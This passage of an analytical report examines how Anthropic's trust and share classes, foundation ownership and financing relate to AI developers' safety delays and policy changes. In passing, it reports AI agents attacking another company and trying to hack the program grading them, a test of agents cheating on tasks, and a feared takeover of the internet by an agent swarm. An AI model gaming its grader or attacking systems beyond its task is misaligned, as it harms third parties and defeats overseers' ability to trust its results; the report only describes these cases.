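| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors, with no general vote | No |
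| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Issuing more shares can't reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote, and they would keep it even if they gave away nearly all their ordinary shares. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast their Class F votes. If they can't form a majority, those votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The founders lose the 50.1% once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

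The suppliers' lack of votes matters more now that they own more of the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven suppliers and chipmakers, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought all the shares in the $26 billion private placement. Google's $10 billion purchase also halved its remaining conditional funding, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic already has the $10 billion Google paid for the shares, so it can't lose that money by missing a revenue target during a delay.

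#### The trust's fourth director

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first and eventually three. The trust now elects four of seven directors, but it fully controls only three of those seats. The founders' votes decide three others.

The trust nominates the remaining director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control this committee. The committee can also block the trust from removing the director, unless the director is accused of misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees decide by vote, according to 凤凰网, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

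One of the trust's four seats was also empty in October 2026, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive broke tied votes under the charter in force before the listing. If the new charter kept that rule, Amodei could break a tie over a delay until someone filled the seat.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They have no financial stake, so they don't face the same temptation as OpenAI's foundation. But the four trustees in office at the listing were specialists in global health, central banking, national security and physics. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees without a background in AI safety would have to rely on others to judge whether a model's test results justified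 a delay.

#### Who can enforce or dissolve the trust?

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of particular people, so its founding agreement has to specify who can enforce it. That agreement gives this power to the trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company.

To sue, outside shareholders need at least 10% of the relevant votes, which exclude the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. Sharma points out that they must have held this much for a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends. Investors who first bought in the listing therefore can't qualify until November 2027. Amazon and Google hold 28% of the company in shares without votes, but even excluding those, 10% of the votes would cost tens of billions of dollars. The founders, whom the trust is meant to restrain,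 are among the few who could qualify, because their own ordinary shares are worth about $148 billion.

Before the trust agreement was public, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not explaining how shareholders could apparently overrule the trust. NPR has since reported that dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders.

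If the Class F share counts in that vote, seven founders can win it by voting together. Otherwise they need other shareholders' votes. Founders and staff together probably hold between a quarter and a half of the ordinary shares, so some outside investors might have to join them. Tallarita and Mowshowitz both describe the founders as needing the employees' support to override the trust.

### Two disagreements at Anthropic

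Suppose Anthropic's trustees want to delay a model for two months of extra tests, while the founders and staff want to release it. The trustees can't simply order a delay, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. Anthropic's safety policy requires the trust's approval in one narrow case, when the company's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

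Otherwise, the trustees have to act through the board. They could persuade the three directors they fully control, or replace them with people who favour a delay. They would then need one more vote. If the seventh director opposed the delay, the trustees could try to replace that director, but the nominating committee could refuse and leave the decision to the employees, who want the release. Even if the trustees won, the model might already be on sale by then.

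The founders could respond to a successful delay by trying to dissolve the trust. This would be hard because any one of the seven could block it. If each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all seven would agree only 48% of the time. But they have worked together for years and might well agree with one another. They could also threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, which would put the board in the position OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

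The trustees' best chance is therefore to win over a fourth director or at least one founder. They could also object publicly, which might worry customers, regulators and some of the staff.

If the founders and staff want the delay and the trustees oppose it, perhaps because they think a less careful rival would take the lead, Amodei can withhold the model. The trustees would need four directors to overrule or dismiss him, and the committee and employees could keep an opponent out of the seventh seat. Outside shareholders can't outvote united founders in a general vote. The shareholders could sue, but a court would probably accept that the directors had balanced profit against the public interest.

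Anthropic's structure therefore protects founders who want to wait much better than it restrains founders who don't. It removes most of investors' formal power to oppose a delay, which is an achievement for a company worth more than $1 trillion. But it relies on the judgement of the seven founders, who also gain most from the company's success.

The balance of power will change as founders leave. Once the Class F share disappears, ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors that the founders now choose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point. The trustees would then face less resistance from the founders but more from investors.

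### Are foundation-owned companies more careful?

Foundations control many Danish companies, including Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the company's shares but has about three quarters of the votes. Such foundations usually can't sell control and have no owners of their own demanding dividends, so they should be able to wait a long time for profits.

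Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies (*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, 2018). Less debt leaves more money to fund a delay and reduces the incentive to gamble with lenders' money. However, founders tend to leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so these companies may have been stronger to begin with. They also survive partly because nobody can buy them without the foundation's consent.

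Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies did better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. This is a reason for concern about OpenAI's overlapping boards, although the study did not measure safety.

A foundation can also lose patience when a rival takes the lead. After Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation decided in 2025 that the board had reacted too slowly. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over. Regulators still require Novo Nordisk to test its drugs before selling them, whoever owns the company, but most AI developers face no comparable rule.

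Foundation ownership didn't keep the German engineering company Bosch out of the diesel scandal either. A charitable foundation owns nearly all of Bosch's capital, and a separate trust holds nearly all the votes, an arrangement that somewhat resembles Anthropic's. In 2019 Bosch accepted a €90 million fine for negligence after supplying carmakers with engine controls whose software helped cars cheat emissions tests. We can't tell from this one case, or from Thomsen and colleagues' results on debt and survival, whether foundation-owned companies cause more or less harm than others.

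Patience alone doesn't ensure that an owner will wait. A patient owner values future profits more, so is more likely to wait if a failed release would destroy the business. But if the failure would hurt only outsiders, the owner keeps those profits even if the release fails. Even the most patient owner would then prefer to release, because releasing yields an average of 75 and waiting yields 70.

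Patience can even make a race worse. If a failure would destroy the future business but waiting would let rivals take 30% of it, an owner who values that business at 100 gets 150 on average from releasing and 140 from waiting. A more patient owner who values it at 200 gets 225 from releasing and 210 from waiting, so the advantage of releasing grows from 10 to 15.

A foundation or trust makes a company more careful about harm to outsiders only if its directors take that harm into account. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated purposes are to give its companies a stable basis and to support research and social causes. OpenAI's mission and Anthropic's charter go further and include the benefit of humanity, but the people in charge still have to decide whether a particular delay would serve it.

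## Have differently financed developers behaved differently?

Since the start of 2025, developers with very different sources of funding have held models back for safety reasons, usually for less than three months. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also rewritten their safety policies so that some precautions depend on what rivals do. The differences in how the companies have behaved are only loosely related to how they are financed.

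### Models that developers held back

The table lists the main delays and restrictions that developers announced. The costs are rough estimates.

| When | Developer and main sources of money | What it held back | How long | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI (private investors, customers) | A ChatGPT update that flattered users too readily | Withdrawn within days of release | Small, since the older version still worked |
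| May to August 2025 | Google (advertising and cloud profits) | Deep Think, a more powerful mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for extra safety tests | About ten weeks | Small, since only top-tier subscribers would get it |
| July 2025 | OpenAI (private investors, customers) | A model that anyone could download, for extra safety tests | About three weeks | Small, since the model was free |
| November 2025 | Google (advertising and cloud profits) | The Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, for extra safety tests | About two weeks | Small |
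| April to June 2026 | Anthropic (private investors, customers) | Claude Mythos, because of its skill at cyberattacks | About two months until a public version | Some lost sales |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI (private investors, customers) | Parts of its frontier development, after its agents attacked another company | Unclear | Unclear |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic (private investors, customers, then public shareholders) | General release of new frontier models, until it had better misuse filters | Unclear | At worst about $8 billion a quarter |
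| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic (the same, with public shareholders from 19 November) | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | At most about $2.7 billion of idle research compute |

The last estimate assumes that all of Anthropic's research chips stood idle for six weeks, which they surely didn't, yet it is only 2% of what the company held in September. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. The delay's main purpose was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

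Mythos is a more striking case, because Anthropic kept its strongest model from nearly all its customers. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that from April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview to about 150 organisations so that they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. In June it released two versions of a newer model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable 5, passes requests on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic made it available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

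The restriction did not obviously reduce Anthropic's revenue, which grew 144% that quarter. But Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring and might have struggled to offer a large new model to everyone. A developer with spare chips would have given up more revenue by imposing the same restriction.

Customers later influenced how Anthropic protected Fable. The company wanted to keep records of how people used the model to detect misuse, but Mowshowitz lists data retention among Fable's commercial problems in the third quarter. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without Anthropic keeping records. The new system may protect both privacy and safety, but in the meantime Anthropic probably became less able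 to detect misuse.

OpenAI's pause followed an accident in which a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a "generational leap", so the pause can't have delayed its main launch for long.

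Meta and xAI have mostly restricted products they had already released. In January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image editing after users made sexualised pictures of real people, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Meta did postpone its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, but the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve its performance. Meta could evidently afford to hold back an expensive model when it had a commercial reason.

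### Promises that came to depend on rivals

In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes how it will handle dangerous abilities in its models. The new version said Google's adoption of the framework's precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google also dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, citing global competition.

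OpenAI followed in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first announce the change and check that it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk.

Anthropic had promised more than either of them. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic first narrowed the policy in May 2025, the month it began applying a stricter security standard. It removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that standard, arguing that its models weren't yet dangerous enough to need that protection.

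In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that governments had become less interested in safety rules. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition".

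A board member defended the change as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Myers used the same image to explain why binding promises can be useful. Anthropic's argument is reasonable if a pause would only let a less careful rival take the lead. But the change also removes the promise just when commercial pressure to break it is strongest.

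Critics objected that Anthropic had changed what it promised. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had never described the old policy as depending on other companies. GovAI notes in Anthropic's favour that the company didn't lower any existing safeguard.

Anthropic wasn't short of money at the time, having announced $30 billion of new private investment 12 days earlier.

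xAI had made fewer promises to weaken. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety policy and published one in August. In July it released Grok 4 without a public safety report.

### Who decides at Anthropic now?

Before each release, a team at Anthropic studies whether the model could help cyberattackers, according to Sharma. The company then decides case by case whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold it. A board committee helps oversee safety and security.

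Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out a separate process for catastrophic risks. Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

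The board and the trust must both approve the report only if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision. Suppose Anthropic found that a model could help people build biological weapons, but argued that it added little danger because a rival's model could already do so. The two executives couldn't then go ahead alone. But they would presumably judge whether the argument played a major role.

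Anthropic (2026) says that since April 2026 the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer. But the board need only consult the trust before changing the policy. Anthropic had promised to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 employees.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race against a competitor without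 strong safeguards. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

One test for the threshold in these rules is whether AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. Because progress compounds, a field that normally improves ninefold in a year would have to improve 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and said that its newest released model probably hadn't crossed the threshold by itself.

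Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to prove that stricter safeguards were ready or stop training, but the new policy left that decision to the company. Anthropic had moved its next pretraining run to January, but the policy probably didn't require this, because Amodei describes American developers as only a few months apart.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of the signatories presumably owned shares in their employers, so a financial stake doesn't rule out support for a slowdown, at least one shared among developers.

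Amodei's essay followed in September. He cited AI's growing role in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

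Amodei's two essays separate what Anthropic does alone from what it wants everyone to do.

| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What it wants from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives them access like that of employees | The same at every frontier developer |
| Waiting before a new model helps build its successors | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it |
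| Limiting the pace of progress | Paused some releases and delayed one pretraining run | Common limits in democratic countries, with government support |
| Agreement with China | None | International coordination, with checks on compliance |

Most measures that might make Anthropic lose its position are in the last column. In the one exception, Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on what the company's leaders believe rather than on rivals.

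In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) estimates how much time the 14-day wait would gain. He supposes that six more generations of models will take AI beyond human control, in which case six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. On the same assumption, the wait that Amodei wants for everyone would gain 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

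The companies behind these calls have little in common financially, yet none offered to delay for long on its own. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said earlier in 2026 that no company could slow down by itself. Both companies could pay for a long delay, so their heads must have meant that they would lose ground.

### Sincere warning or commercial interest?

Some critics of these calls think the companies should do much more, while others suspect them of exaggerating the danger to win favourable rules.

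Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he thinks Anthropic is trying its best. In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged employees who care about safety to leave frontier companies. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

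Resignations can warn the public, but they may also leave a company with fewer people who would support a delay. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power employees have when they act together, so a large group threatening to leave might achieve more than the same people leaving one at a time.

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that it comes second to his commercial aims, because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the listing. He also doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so lower-paid evaluators may apply for them. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal authority.

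The first results partly answer this objection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks before the listing, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

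David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. A leading company could gain from rules that rivals find harder to meet, especially if it already follows them. But a long ban on using new models for research could hurt the leader most, because its models help its research more than rivals' weaker models help theirs.

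Amodei says that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards by leading it, since rivals copy practices that attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company trying to stay in front also makes its rivals hurry.

Companies' political activity is another way to judge their sincerity. A developer that wants everyone to slow down but fears moving first should welcome rules that also bind its rivals. Axios reports that New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. The American government has its own reason to reject a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

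### The lawsuit against slowing down together

Six days after Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

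Public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, but the case could discourage companies from going further. Successful plaintiffs in American competition cases can collect three times their losses, and the defendants have many subscribers. All four companies face the same kind of risk however they raise money, though Alphabet has the most assets a court could take.

A company that delays a model on its own runs little antitrust risk because it hasn't made an agreement with a rival. But developers say they could bear a slowdown only if their rivals joined it, and competition law discourages that kind of joint slowdown. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the problem. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

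### How well do the theories fit?

The race model, in which companies act alike because each expects the others to go ahead, fits this record better than any theory based on financing. Google made its precautions depend on what rivals did a year before Anthropic did the same, although Google could more easily afford to wait. The longest delays also came when the companies had little to lose by waiting. Google held back an optional mode while it kept selling its ordinary models, and Anthropic restricted Mythos when it was short of chips and appeared to lead in cybersecurity.

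OpenAI's history also counts against the idea that more money gives developers more time for testing. Testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some had only days to test new models. OpenAI had far more money by then, but also stronger rivals. The company said automated tests had made its work faster, which may explain part of the change.

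Alphabet and Meta have similar sources of money, and founders control both companies, but they responded differently to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the summer of 2025, Google signed the code, while Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, despite depending on outside investors. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

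xAI is the best fit for the prediction that debt encourages risk. It released Grok 4 without a safety report at about the time it was borrowing at high interest rates. But it was also trying to catch up with its rivals, and Musk might have made the same choice without the debt.

The evidence on public shareholders is more encouraging so far. On the morning Amodei disclosed the six-week pretraining delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85, The Straits Times reports. They had fallen below the $83 offering price the week before, so the rise may have been partly a recovery, but investors at least didn't treat the delay as a disaster. However, Anthropic must have chosen the delay by November, when it had only just listed, so this doesn't show how it will act after a year of shareholder pressure.

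Safety also varies within a single company. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published a test of how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. That gap is wider than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Grok 4.7 (50.9%). The same parent company paid for both Google models, so financing can't explain all the variation in safety. A developer could also do well on this test but be unwilling to slow down for safety, or the reverse.

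### Why five companies can't settle the question

Even a perfect match between financing and caution among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would be weak evidence. Suppose Google and Meta, the two with large advertising profits, had been the two most cautious. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so this would happen by luck one time in ten. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in twenty.

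Financing changes quickly (within this record, Anthropic went from private to public and SpaceX absorbed xAI), so counting each year as a separate case would give more data. But the models became more dangerous over the same years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of financing. Anthropic announced more delays in 2026 than in 2025. It was much richer in 2026, but it also had much more reason to worry about its models.

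A company's attitude to safety can also shape its financing. Nolan reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. They then gave investors few votes. If Anthropic is more cautious than its rivals, its founders' beliefs may explain both the caution and the unusual ownership. Technical position can also affect both financing and caution, since a developer that has fallen behind may find it harder to raise money and harder to wait.

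The record also favours companies that talk about their delays. Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, so it has a reason to announce delays, while Google could postpone a model without telling anyone. In September, OpenAI revealed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't tell whether it was holding the model back for safety, because it was expensive to run, or because it was unfinished.
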